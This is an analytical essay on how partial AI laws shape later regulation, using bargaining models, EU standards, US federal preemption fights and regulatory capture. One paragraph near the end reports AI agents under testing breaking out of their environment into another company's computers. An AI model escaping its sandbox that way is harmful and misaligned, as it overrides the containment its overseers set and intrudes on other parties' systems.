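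In comments on a draft report about frontier AI policy for California, the think tank LawAI said that a compute threshold may come to cover large models that pose little risk, miss smaller ones that have become dangerous, or both. Smaller models can become dangerous through better algorithms, distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output) or longer computation when answering a question. LawAI expected such errors by default, and warned that legislators would probably leave out any means of updating the threshold unless someone championed it. California did provide for a yearly review of its definitions, but the reviewers can only make recommendations to the legislature.

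The original choice of 10^26 looks like second-degree path dependence at worst under Liebowitz and Margolis's test, since nobody in 2023 had a clearly better measure. Keeping it in 2025 is harder to judge. Testing a model's capabilities would measure danger more directly, but it requires a finished model and reliable tests, and a revenue threshold alone wouldn't measure danger at all. Fixing the number in a statute that only another statute can change is the most doubtful decision, because by then legislators had a known and feasible alternative. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the European Commission amend the Act's threshold without a new law.

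The lock-in is also fairly weak. Changing a railway's gauge requires replacing track and rolling stock, but a legislature can lower a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations by amending one line, and companies can keep counting operations as before. The bigger concern is that these laws all use training runs as the trigger, which would be harder to change. If the greatest risks came to depend on how many copies of a model a company runs, or on what it lets them do unsupervised, the definitions, reporting forms and exemptions built around training would all need to change together.

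### Europe's unfinished standards

The EU's AI Act leaves much more of the detail to others. For high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, it sets broad requirements for things like data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Technical standards are supposed to specify what a company must do to meet these requirements. A company that follows a standard the Commission has formally recognised is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law.

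Two private associations of national standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards through a joint committee on AI. Industry supplies many of the experts, which gives companies a way to influence the details. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but the committee missed the deadline of the end of April 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone these duties until the standards and other support were ready, but no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

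Here the set-up costs came before most of the benefits. In the break-even condition, a delay of a year or more lowers b, the good the law does by itself, but it also lowers the cost of changing course, at least for a while. According to Puffert, David later argued that lock-in can happen too early, before anyone knows how well the alternatives would perform. Until the standards are final, few companies will have redesigned their products to fit them, and the committee can still take account of AI systems that hardly existed when it got the request.

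That freedom will shrink once companies begin to certify products. Stix expected in 2021 that the Act would lead to new bodies to test, certify and inspect AI systems. Those bodies will train staff and buy tools for particular tests, and companies that have paid for one certificate will be reluctant to pay for a different one. As with the coal wagons, the tests, tools and certificates will have to change together. But the committee can revise one standard without reopening the Act, whereas the railways could do little about their wagons until the law changed. Europe's arrangement could therefore be more flexible than a detailed statute, provided that the committee updates its standards faster than it wrote the first ones.

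### What an agency starts out as

Stix argued more broadly that each choice a government makes when setting up an AI agency affects what the agency could later become. The government has to settle the agency's purpose (what it is meant to do), its geography (who belongs to it and how far its jurisdiction reaches) and its capacity (its staff and infrastructure).

Stix described four roles for an agency: coordinating, analysing, developing and investigating. A coordinating agency helps its members share lessons and avoid duplicated work, and they trust it partly because it has no political agenda of its own. It can only amplify interests that its members already share. This makes it easy to create but awkward to strengthen, because members who joined a neutral forum have not agreed to let it investigate them. Similarly, a body open only to like-minded countries can agree faster, but it may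 exclude the countries that a later treaty most needs. An agency that has hired lawyers and policy analysts also cannot start testing frontier models simply because a new law requires it to.

This is a reason to choose an agency's first form with care, but AI institutions have been easier to change since 2021 than the argument suggests. The United States created an AI Safety Institute under President Biden to test advanced models and develop guidance. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its emphasis towards innovation and national security. The staff and their testing skills lasted better than the institute's purpose, which the administration could change by announcement. Together with the revocation of Executive Order 14110, this suggests that early AI institutions not established by statute are more likely to be too easy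 to undo than too hard to undo.

Stix also noted that some scholars think governments may find it easier to add an institution than to change or dismantle one. If so, a weak coordinating body need not block a strong inspectorate, because a legislature could create the inspectorate alongside it. The older body would become an obstacle only if it competed for the same budget or legal authority, or gave legislators an excuse to say someone was already dealing with the problem.

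Refusing an early standard or agency can also make later change harder. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, warns that if governments respond too slowly, patterns of investment and dependence on AI infrastructure may become locked in before any rules can shape them. Herrera's framework is conceptual and does not test this claim, but the claim follows from the same reasoning as Arthur's model. Every hospital, bank or ministry that builds its work around unregulated AI systems makes those systems harder to regulate later. As this continues, the chance of reaching the better regime without the early step (p0 in the break-even condition) falls. Critics who say that an early rule will be hard to replace need to compare it with the habits that would form without it, which may be no easier to change.

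## How a partial law changes the next negotiation

A law can make the next law harder to pass even if replacing it would take little money or effort. Legislators negotiating a new policy compare each proposal with the status quo, the policy that stays in force if they fail to agree. A partial law becomes the new status quo, so it changes what each side will accept next time.

In the late 1970s Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal built a model of this kind of bargaining that many others have since extended. A proposer offers a policy, and a veto player can accept or refuse it but not amend it. If they refuse, the status quo continues. For example, a school board might get voters to approve a bigger budget than most of them want if a "no" vote would close the schools.

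Suppose the possible policies lie on a line, with stricter regulation further to the left. The veto player accepts any proposal that is at least as close to their own ideal as the status quo is. If the veto player's ideal is r and the status quo is s, a proposer who wants stricter rules can move the policy as far as

2r − s,

which is the same distance from r on the other side. A veto player at 0 who faces a status quo of 1 will accept −1, and if the status quo were 3, the same person would accept −3. But if the status quo is already 0, the veto player will refuse any change. The proposer can therefore extract more from a veto player who dislikes the status quo more, and a partial law that makes the status quo tolerable weakens the proposer's hand.

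### Holding back to get more later

Romer and Rosenthal took the status quo as fixed. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2017), in *Dynamics of Policymaking*, added a second round of bargaining, in which the policy from the first round is the status quo. Between the two rounds, an election may replace the proposer, the veto player or both. Each player's loss in a round is the squared distance between the policy and their ideal. The proposer looks ahead to the second round, but in the basic version the first veto player considers only a proposal's immediate effect.

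In this example, a reformer's ideal policy is at −5, the status quo is at +1, and today's veto player is at 0, so the reformer can pass any policy from +1 to −1. The reformer will also write the next proposal, and the later period counts five times as much as the present one, perhaps because it will last longer. The table shows the later policy and the reformer's total loss for three choices today, depending on who holds the veto after the election.

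| Policy today | Friendly successor (−2) | Same veto player (0) | Hostile successor (+2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reform (−1) | −3, loss 36 | −1, loss 96 | −1, loss 96 |
| Half-step (0) | −4, loss 30 | 0, loss 150 | 0, loss 150 |
| No reform (+1) | −5, loss 36 | −1, loss 116 | +1, loss 216 |

If a friendly successor is certain, the reformer should move the policy only to 0 today, even though the current veto player would accept −1. Full reform to −1 leaves the status quo one unit from the successor's ideal of −2, so the reformer can later move the policy only to −3. The total loss is 4² today plus 5 × 2² later, or 36. Passing nothing leaves the status quo three units from the successor's ideal, so the reformer can later get its own ideal of −5, but it loses 6² = 36 in the meantime. Moving to 0 today allows a later move to −4, for a total loss of 25 + 5 = 30, and no other policy available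 today does better.

The result changes quickly once the election is uncertain. A hostile successor at +2 will not accept anything stricter than the current law, so whatever the reformer passes today stays in force. If the successor is friendly with probability q and hostile otherwise, the reformer's best policy today is −5(1 − q), or −1, the veto player's limit, if the formula gives a lower number. Holding back is better than full reform only if q is above 80 percent. At 90 percent the best policy is −0.5, so the reformer gives up a quarter of the available movement. Stopping at 0 beats full reform only when q is above 90 percent.

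Refusing all reform does worse still. In this example, it never beats full reform and ties with it only when a friendly successor is certain. Even a reformer who cared only about the later period would need to be more than 83 percent sure of a friendly successor before passing nothing made sense.

Buisseret and Bernhardt found the same pattern more generally. A proposer should hold back when the next proposer and veto player will probably agree about which way to move, and push ahead when they will probably block each other. A president who expects a bad midterm election should therefore hurry. A reformer who fears that opponents will become both proposer and veto player also has reason to hold back, because a hostile veto player will accept a more extreme replacement for a strict law than for a moderate one. With a veto player at +2, an opponent of regulation could replace a law at −1 with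 a policy at +5, but could move a status quo at +1 only to +3.

Their model also implies that legislators should introduce more bills early in a term, when the next chance to revise a policy is furthest away. In the US Congress between 1974 and 2013, members introduced 35 percent of each two-year term's bills in the first four months and almost 70 percent in the first year. This pattern fits the model but only weakly supports it, since members also reintroduce old bills at the start of a term and have little reason to introduce new ones just before it ends.

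### The danger of a comfortable compromise

The middle column of the table shows that if the veto player will not change, the reformer's loss is 96 with full reform, 116 with no reform and 150 with the half-step. The half-step puts the policy exactly where the veto player wants it, so nobody can get the veto player to accept another change. Passing nothing would have been better, because the reformer could have used the veto player's dislike of the old status quo in the next round.

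Reformers often cannot control a bill's text and can only help pass or kill it. Suppose someone else offers the half-step to 0, the same veto player will stay, and the election will decide who writes the next proposal. If reformers pass the half-step, they lose 150 whoever wins. If they kill it and a reformer wins, the policy later moves from +1 to −1 and they lose 116 in total. If they kill it and an opponent wins, the policy stays at +1 and they lose 216. Killing the half-step gives reformers a lower expected loss if they have more than a 66 percent chance of controlling the next proposal.

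This condition is fairly hard to meet, but politicians are sometimes that confident before an election. It also implies that reformers should be wary of a bill that the other side would be happy to keep forever. A bill at −1, which the veto player only just accepts, is still worth taking in this situation. With it, reformers lose 96 if a reformer wins and 196 if an opponent does, which in either case is 20 less than they would lose by waiting.

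### Conceding a little to prevent more

Opponents of reform can use the same reasoning. Suppose an opponent at +5 writes today's bill but is certain that a reformer will write the next one and that a friendly veto player at −2 will approve it. If the opponent does nothing, the policy will later move to −5. If the opponent passes the strictest law that today's veto player would accept, −1, the policy will later move only to −3. With the same weights, this concession cuts the opponent's total loss from 516 to 356, so the opponent proposes −1. A reformer in the same position would have proposed 0.

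Buisseret and Bernhardt proved that such reversals happen whenever reformers are likely to hold both positions after the election and the players care enough about the future. A generous offer from an opponent may therefore be a sign that reformers are about to become stronger, but that doesn't mean they should refuse it. In the example, the reformer loses 36 either by accepting the offer of −1 or by waiting, and accepting is better if there is any doubt about the election.

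The case for waiting gets weaker still if today's veto player also looks ahead. A veto player at 0 who is certain of a friendly successor would face a policy of −5 later by refusing everything, for a total loss of 126, and so would rather accept any policy down to about −4.6 today. The reformer can therefore ask for nearly everything at once and has no reason to hold back. Foresight leaves the veto player worse off, because a short-sighted one would have faced the reformer's half-step and lost only 80.

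Politicians sometimes argue this way in public. The German chancellor Gerhard Schröder, a Social Democrat, defended his Agenda 2010 market reforms by arguing that if his side did not modernise the social market economy, unchecked market forces would do so and sweep the social part aside.

### Reformers and opponents who looked ahead

Buisseret and Bernhardt illustrate their argument with several historical cases, including Britain's Second Reform Act of 1867. Historians long puzzled over why a Conservative government passed the act, which gave many working-class men the vote. Some historians they cite describe it as an early concession to public opinion and say it postponed further reform for nearly twenty years. The Conservatives also had a simpler motive, which was to take credit for reform after a Liberal government had failed to pass its own bill the year before. The reformers of 1867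 got a large extension of the vote at once and another in 1884, so it's hard to argue that they should have refused the first.

The House of Lords is a better example of a concession that protected an institution. In 1958 another Conservative government allowed people to join for life without inheriting a title, and let women sit there. The Labour leader Hugh Gaitskell objected that the bill left the chamber's powers unchanged and merely put "a cloak of respectability" on it. Forty years later the Conservative politician Andrew Tyrie wrote approvingly that these reforms had modernised the Lords enough to protect it from abolition.

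In 1969, Labour MPs who wanted to abolish the House of Lords therefore faced a choice much like the one over a weak AI bill. Their own government proposed to restrict hereditary peers' voting rights and reduce the chamber's power to delay laws. Michael Foot led left-wing members who feared that a reformed chamber would have more legitimacy and last longer, and they helped defeat the plan. Foot may have been right about the effect of reform, but most hereditary peers then kept their seats for another thirty years, and Britain still has a House of Lords. In terms of the break-even condition, Foot's side gave up the benefit of the reform itself (b) to protect a chance of abolition (p0) that was evidently small.

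The third case is the American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. A grassroots coalition called TheClean.org opposed it, asking how anyone would mobilise the public for stronger measures after a celebrated "landmark" law. This argument concerns public demand more than bargaining. The bill passed the House but never got a vote in the Senate. The coalition was small and deserves little of the blame for the bill's failure, but that failure did not soon lead to a stronger law. Congress passed no comparable climate law until 2022, and that one relied on subsidies instead of a cap.

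The most successful refusal that Buisseret and Bernhardt mention comes from the campaign against school segregation in the United States. After the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, lawyers for the civil rights organisation NAACP would not settle for promises to improve segregated schools, even where local families might have agreed. After local authorities in one Mississippi community closed its segregated school, a lawyer named Bell, who advised the community for the NAACP, warned that it would get support for a suit seeking full desegregation, but not for one seeking only to reopen the school. The community eventually sued for desegregation in 1963. The lawyers had good reason to hold out, because the Supreme Court had already accepted their principle, but local families suffered from the delay.

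These cases show that politicians and campaigners do make the calculation in the model. They are much weaker evidence that the calculation is usually correct, since Buisseret and Bernhardt chose them as illustrations and we can't know what would have happened if the decisions in 1867 and 1969 had gone the other way.

### What the model leaves out

For AI policy, the model's most serious omission is the harm that people suffer while they wait for a stronger law. In the model, the reformer takes a fixed loss from a weak law in the first period, and everyone then reaches the second period safely. In the case most favourable to holding back, a friendly successor is certain, and the reformer loses 30 with the half-step and 36 with full reform. If the weaker law also causes more than 6 units of extra harm before the next negotiation, that advantage disappears. A one-percentage-point increase in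 the chance of a disaster with a loss of 600 would cancel it. Such a disaster would be less than three times as bad for the reformer as keeping the original status quo in both periods, which produces a loss of 216.

Some disasters would also end the bargaining, so a person who thinks AI might kill everyone within a few years cannot count on a second round. But the same person will care a great deal about how strict the final law is, which makes a better deal more valuable. Weighing these considerations requires an estimate of how much protection the weaker law gives in the meantime.

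Buisseret and Bernhardt also assume that today's policy does not affect who wins the next election or what voters want, though they acknowledge that in reality it can. They further assume that the players know what each policy will do, whereas in AI policy, legislators may learn more by waiting. Anton Leicht, who works on AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, gave this reason for caution in *A Moving Target* in July 2025. He observed that EU legislators first aimed the AI Act at finished applications, then added rules for large general-purpose models, and then had to adjust again when developers began to spend more computing power on answering questions. He did not think anyone yet knew enough to design a comprehensive law. He still favoured immediate transparency rules, because they would be useful however the technology developed and would help legislators see where it was heading.

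Finally, the model puts every policy on a single line from strict to lax. The American dispute over federal preemption has at least two dimensions, how strict the rules are and who makes them, which allows trades that would be impossible on a single line. For example, a company might accept stricter rules if the same rules applied nationwide.

### From a moratorium to a trade

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing nearly all laws aimed at AI, without putting federal rules in their place. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) reports that supporters then renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", cut it to five years, exempted laws that treat AI like any other technology, and tied it to federal money for broadband. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Leicht thought the fight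 had been closer than the vote suggested.

The moratorium offered its opponents no new protection, so they were not turning down an incremental step. But their victory changed the next negotiation. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, explained that a budget bill can pass the Senate without votes from the minority party, while an ordinary bill needs 60 votes, which at the time meant seven Democrats. Anyone who wanted preemption through an ordinary bill would have to offer some real federal policy in return. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the proposers now had to satisfy a different veto player. Republicans tried again in November 2025, this time through the annual defense bill, and Bullock expected that attempt to fail too.

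The states meanwhile kept changing the status quo. President Trump warned them in December 2025 not to regulate AI, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months later they were increasingly doing so. In March 2026, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill that would override at least some state laws. House Democrats introduced a rival bill the same day, the GUARDRAILS Act, to defend the states' right to make their own AI laws. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* covered both.

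Each new state law gives AI companies another set of rules to follow, so they should be willing to concede more for a single national standard as the status quo gets worse for them. Preemption of state laws is therefore the most valuable thing that supporters of AI safety have to trade. If they trade it for a weak federal law, the companies will have what they wanted most and little reason to negotiate again. This bargaining argument against a partial federal law holds even if the law can be repealed.

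Leicht made the opposite case before the midterms in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, arguing that supporters of AI safety should trade preemption for narrow but strong federal rules on frontier models while they still could. He accepted that public concern about AI was rising and would strengthen them against the industry. But voters were worried about jobs and children, and he expected groups working on those issues to dominate later laws. These groups would have little reason to protect a clause on catastrophic risk if dropping it would help their bill pass. In the worked example, q is therefore the chance of a veto player who is friendly to frontier safety in particular, which could be much lower than the chance of one who is friendly to AI regulation in general.

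Bullock, by contrast, wanted preemption to proceed in small steps, with each federal law overriding only the state laws it replaced. A federal duty to protect whistleblowers, for example, would displace state whistleblower rules and leave other state laws alone. He pointed out that the United States had divided authority over earlier technologies through decades of adjustment. Cities were the main regulators of electric power at first, and states began to take over in 1907. Congress gave a federal agency authority over interstate sales in 1935, after courts had struck down state rules. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it stopped states from regulating rates, routes and services but let them keep many other laws, including those on airport zoning and damaged luggage.

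This history is some evidence against the fear that a first federal law would fix the terms for good. However, about fifty years passed between the first homes with electricity and the federal law of 1935, and supporters of strict AI rules doubt that they have that long. Bullock also acknowledged that early state regulation can itself become locked in, which gives supporters of preemption a reason to act before that happens.

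### The June draft and the bet against it

The House draft of June 2026 combined safety rules for frontier developers with a three-year override of state laws on AI development, which was close to the trade Leicht had proposed. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the group that released it. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how companies sell and use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* judged the override far narrower than the 2025 moratorium, but warned that the line between development and use is hard to draw. For instance, a state law about chatbots might require a company to change how it trains a model.

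The draft's direct benefit was also smaller than a list of its duties suggests, because most of those duties closely followed the state laws it would displace. The main addition was a system of federally licensed auditors. The draft was weaker on one point, giving developers 15 days to report most serious safety incidents, while New York and Illinois had set a limit of 72 hours.

Safety groups rejected the draft. Carson, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake", and the group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but he told Roll Call that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. Industry and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls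 facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

A month after the draft came out, Leicht criticised the safety groups' strategy in *The Flood*. As he read it, they believed that time was on their side and that they should defeat any early deal to protect the chance of a better one later. They had also, he said, joined a very broad alliance to fight the moratorium, and many of their allies on child safety and labour would never accept preemption in exchange for rules on frontier AI. The groups' public objections, however, were mostly about the value of state laws. Leicht did not call either choice unreasonable, and he admitted that he liked the draft and that it would probably never have passed anyway.

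Leicht therefore worried most about the effect on later negotiations. Politicians who cared about frontier safety and were willing to make difficult trades had now seen Trahan attacked for trying, and they might decide to stay away from the subject. This reverses the usual worry, because here refusing a partial law, rather than passing it, makes a stronger one less likely. Buisseret and Bernhardt's model leaves out this effect, since it always has a proposer in the second round. Leicht gave no examples of anyone who had been scared off, though, and Trahan herself was not.

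As in the example of the comfortable compromise, whether it made sense to reject the draft depends on how much the other side disliked it. If the draft was close to the most that Republicans and the industry would accept, rejecting it was probably a mistake unless supporters of safety were very sure of gaining power. If the other side would have been happy with it, rejecting it was more sensible. The industry's objections to the auditing rules suggest that the draft was near the limit. But the industry had long wanted preemption, which suggests it would have been happy with the deal, at least until the three years ran out and companies had to bargain for preemption again.

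### Better offers, but no law

The offers did improve. The sponsors spent seven weeks collecting comments before they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and they narrowed the preemption and strengthened the auditing and reporting rules, according to *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office. Bullock called the revised bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", although he still wanted changes. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode found it meaningfully better than the draft. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute welcomed it but wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Leicht thought it was worth pursuing. Trahan's office selected these comments, so they show that the bill had serious supporters but are little evidence of how many people opposed it.

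In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that was stronger in one important respect. It would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. Stan named the negotiators as the Republican majority leader John Thune, the Republican committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had published no text, and they had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. The draft would still override state laws, whereas House plans in November would keep stronger state laws in force.

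This sequence seems to favor those who refused in June. Within eighteen months, the proposals had gone from a long moratorium with nothing in return to a possible federal power to stop dangerous models, and then to plans that would let states go further than Congress. The sequence also counts against Leicht's prediction that frontier safety would get lost among more popular concerns, since Cruz said the Senate talks were about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. But Leicht was partly right, since Cruz had cancelled a committee session planned for before the August recess because he wanted to focus on child safety.

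The July bill is the best evidence that resistance improved the terms, because within weeks its sponsors changed the parts that critics had attacked. But some of the pressure came from people who had offered detailed suggestions rather than outright opposition, and Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, said in the announcement, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, that he had supported the first draft in order to develop a better bill. Nobody can tell how much of the improvement would have happened if the safety groups had backed the draft and asked for amendments.

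Another explanation for the autumn proposals is an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the July bill, cited an escape of this kind as a reason to pass it. Politicians of both parties might have asked for stronger powers after such an incident even if the June draft had already become law. In that case, passing the draft would not have blocked anything.

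Legislators also risk little by making an offer that may never become law. A senator who helps draft a power to block models gets credit for taking the danger seriously and can still let the talks fail over who does the testing. The improvement in the drafts therefore shows that refusing the June version did not end the negotiation, but not that refusal led to more protection, because by early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of these proposals. Still, the public had probably lost little direct benefit from the delay by then, since the June draft would have given developers a year after enactment to arrange their first audit.

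Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Any bill that the old Congress has not passed by then lapses, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the election could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

The election changed who writes the proposals much more than who can veto them. President Trump can still refuse to sign a bill, and most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate. This resembles the case where reformers get to write the next proposal but the veto player's position hasn't changed. Reformers can now ask for whatever the president and enough Republican senators will accept. If the June draft offered less than that, the groups that opposed it were right to wait, but if it offered nearly all of it, they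 gained little from the delay. Plans that leave stronger state laws in force will be an early test, because they give companies less of the preemption that made a federal law attractive to them. Unless the president's position has changed, Democrats may have to put preemption back into the bill to get his signature.

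## How regulated companies gain from partial rules

The bargaining models treat each side's strength and wishes as fixed, but a law can change both. Some people will profit from a partial law, which gives them a reason to oppose both repeal and stricter rules.

The worst case is *regulatory capture*, in which regulation is shaped to serve the regulated industry, or its leading firms, at the public's expense. Most accounts of it start from Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase.

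### Why a small industry can beat a large public

Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for itself and that it works mainly for the industry's benefit. One of his examples was the American limit on oil imports, which by his figures cost the country at least $5 billion a year. That was about $25 per person, too little to make most people study oil policy, while each refinery had a great deal at stake. Stigler took this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021). Everyone in a large group benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they contributed, so most people leave the work to others, while a small group of producers can organise more easily.

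Stigler also predicted that industries would often prefer limits on new competitors to cash subsidies, because a subsidy attracts new firms that share it. When he wrote, the American airline regulator had not let in any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. In trucking, thousands of firms applied for federal licences each year, yet the number of licensed carriers fell from about 20,800 in 1945 to 15,900 in 1959. Railways also stood to gain from truck regulation. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

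Stigler's statistical evidence was weaker. He tested whether larger and more urban occupations got licensing laws sooner, but more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. A later ProMarket essay says he overclaimed, and gives his most famous line, that regulation is acquired by the industry, as the main example.

The economist Sam Peltzman takes a more moderate view, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. Proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can bear the cost more easily than a small one. The American banking reforms of 2010 made banks safer, but their compliance costs led many smaller banks to close. Arguments about capture are therefore hard to settle by asking who gains from a rule.

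### Two opposite fears about AI

Some people who warn of capture in AI policy fear that companies will keep the rules weak. After Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published a plan for slowing AI development, Karpf (2026) asked in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Others fear that the biggest companies want strict rules because their smaller rivals could not afford to follow them. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, thought "capture" was too mild a word because big business had originated the rules.

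Both fears could be true of different companies, or of different clauses in one bill, but they affect the break-even condition differently. A rule that shuts out rivals makes AI products more expensive or worse, which reduces b, the step's own benefit. It blocks a better regime only if the companies it protects then resist the next step. Companies may also resist the next step after weak rules, depending on whether they treat those rules as a first step or as the most they will ever accept.

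### Callander's race

Steven Callander's model of risky policy experiments explained how voters can settle for a tolerable outcome. His short chapter *Regulating AI* (2025) turns to the industry's side of the problem and describes regulation as a race between policymakers learning about a technology and an industry growing strong enough to resist them.

The argument starts from the premise that it is hard to predict how a new technology will affect society before people use it. Laboratory tests help only a little. Companies may know more than the government, but they hope to profit from AI and so have reason to withhold bad news. Policymakers therefore learn mostly from experience, which accumulates only as the industry grows.

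Growth also gives an industry political power. Callander says this power depends on how many voters work in the industry or rely on it, whether those voters live in places that decide elections, how much the public sympathises with the industry, and how much money it can spend. By the time policymakers know the right rule, the industry may be strong enough to stop them from passing it.

Whether the government can find the right rule in time to impose it depends on how fast the industry grows. The chapter contains no equations, but an invented example shows why. Suppose the government needs to observe 130 units of total use to find the right rule, and can no longer impose it once the industry sells more than 60 units a year. If sales start at 10 and double every year, total use passes 130 in the fourth year, when the industry is already selling 80. If sales instead grow by half each year,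 total use passes 130 in the fifth year, when the industry is selling only about 51. With slower growth, the government finds the rule a year later but can still impose it, because the industry's power to resist depends on its current sales rather than on total use to date.

Delay can therefore lead to lock-in, as Herrera also warned, but here the cause is the industry's political strength rather than society's dependence on its products.

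Regulating early can lock in an inferior technology. The first companies in the market are also the first to gain political influence, and they can lobby for standards that suit their own technical approach. Later entrants expect this and copy that approach so that the rules can't be used against them, which leaves better designs unexplored. For example, a law requiring developers to monitor the reasoning that their models write out in words might be an excellent safety rule, but it would also protect companies whose models work that way from an entrant whose system did not. Callander regards this kind of lock-in as worse than lock-in from increasing returns, because when a technology spreads through practice, people at least get better at using it.

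### Shielding the regulator or dividing the industry

One of Callander's two remedies is to give AI policy to an independent agency before the industry becomes powerful. The US Senate's 60-vote rule would then make it hard for the industry to weaken the agency's legal powers. The industry might still capture the agency itself, though Callander thinks this is less likely with a new agency created for AI than with an old one. If Congress doesn't create a new agency, it could at least name an existing one in advance, so that companies can't seek out the friendliest. Congress would also have to decide whether lawyers, economists or engineers should run the agency.

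He asks how different American finance might look if Congress had created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau before the abuses of the 2000s. But in February 2025 the Trump administration ordered the bureau to stop most of its work, without any vote in Congress. The 60-vote rule protects the powers an agency starts with, but it would also make a weak agency hard to strengthen.

The other remedy is to let AI companies grow rich but limit the kinds of market power that turn into political power. For instance, a government might separate the part of the industry that has the most money from the part that employs the most voters and enjoys the public's goodwill. A politically divided industry would find it harder to overwhelm legislators, and rival companies might reveal useful information while lobbying against one another. This is in some tension with Callander's own work with Hongyi Li,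 which found that market competition makes it harder to get companies to say what they know about harms.

### The winners of partial reform

Callander presents almost no data to support the argument. The best evidence that early winners can block later reform comes from a very different setting, the former communist countries of Europe and Central Asia in the 1990s.

Economists had expected voters to throw out market reformers, because the reforms would hurt people such as laid-off workers and pensioners before the benefits arrived. Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, found that voters often did, but the reforms mostly survived. In the countries where voters removed reformers, the World Bank's yearly liberalisation scores fell only twice between 1989 and 1994, both times slightly.

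People who had profited from half-finished reform were the worse obstacle. When a government freed foreign trade but still held down prices at home, the managers of state firms could buy oil cheaply and sell it abroad at the world price. They supported the first reform, but freeing domestic prices would have ended their profits, so they tried to block the second. Similarly, bankers who had gained from financial liberalisation opposed measures to bring down inflation, and local officials kept new businesses out of their regions.

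People who profit from a partial reform would lose that concentrated profit if the reform went further, and would receive only a small share of the general benefit. If further reform would be worth $10 billion to a country and a group of traders would get 1 percent of that, they would gain $100 million. If it would also end a trade that earns them $300 million, they will fight it.

Hellman grouped the countries that had avoided war by how far they had reformed:

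| Extent of reform | GDP in 1994 (1989 = 100) | Rise in inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 83 | 18% |
| High intermediate | 65 | 43% |
| Low intermediate | 57 | 53% |
| Slow | 72 | 30% |

The inequality figures are changes in the Gini coefficient, a standard measure, between 1987–88 and 1993–94. Countries that stopped partway did worse on both counts than those that went furthest and those that had hardly begun. In Russia, inequality doubled, and the richest fifth's share of income rose by 20 percentage points.

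This resembles the three-policy example, in which two policies together were worth less than one alone, except that here somebody profits from the bad combination. But Hellman acknowledged that the figures could not prove causation. The five advanced reformers (the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Slovakia and Slovenia) were all close to Western Europe and hoping to join the European Union, which may explain both their reforms and their better results.

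Hellman also found that countries with freer elections and broader coalition governments had reformed more, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.72. He concluded that the way to restrain the winners was to give the losers more say. Economists had often recommended shielding reformers from voters instead.

### Who the winners would be in AI

Several groups would gain early from a law like the June House draft. Large developers would get their single national standard, licensed auditors would get guaranteed customers, and agencies would have budgets to protect. Compliance firms earn more when rules are complicated, so they would gain too, and they might resist a simpler system even if it were stricter.

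Auditors would have only a small stake in partial rules at first. If ten developers each paid for two audits a year at $5 million apiece, the auditors' total revenue would be $100 million a year, far less than the developers have at stake. Auditors would also welcome rules that required more auditing. They would mainly resist changes that replaced them with government inspectors or left them with nothing to audit, such as a ban on training the most capable models.

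AI developers differ from Hellman's winners in that stricter rules might keep their competitors out, whereas further market reform would have brought competitors in. A large developer could welcome a licence that it was sure to get and its rivals were not. It has much more reason to oppose a licence that the government might refuse it, or a limit on how fast its own models can improve. After a partial law, the stricter rules that are hardest to pass are therefore probably those that could stop the leading companies as well as the small ones.

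### What the lobbying and the money show

In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the AI industry influences policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems politicians discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence on academic research. The experts worried mainly that companies would get weak rules or none. The interviews took place before any American state had passed a frontier safety law, and they recorded what experts believed, not how often companies had succeeded.

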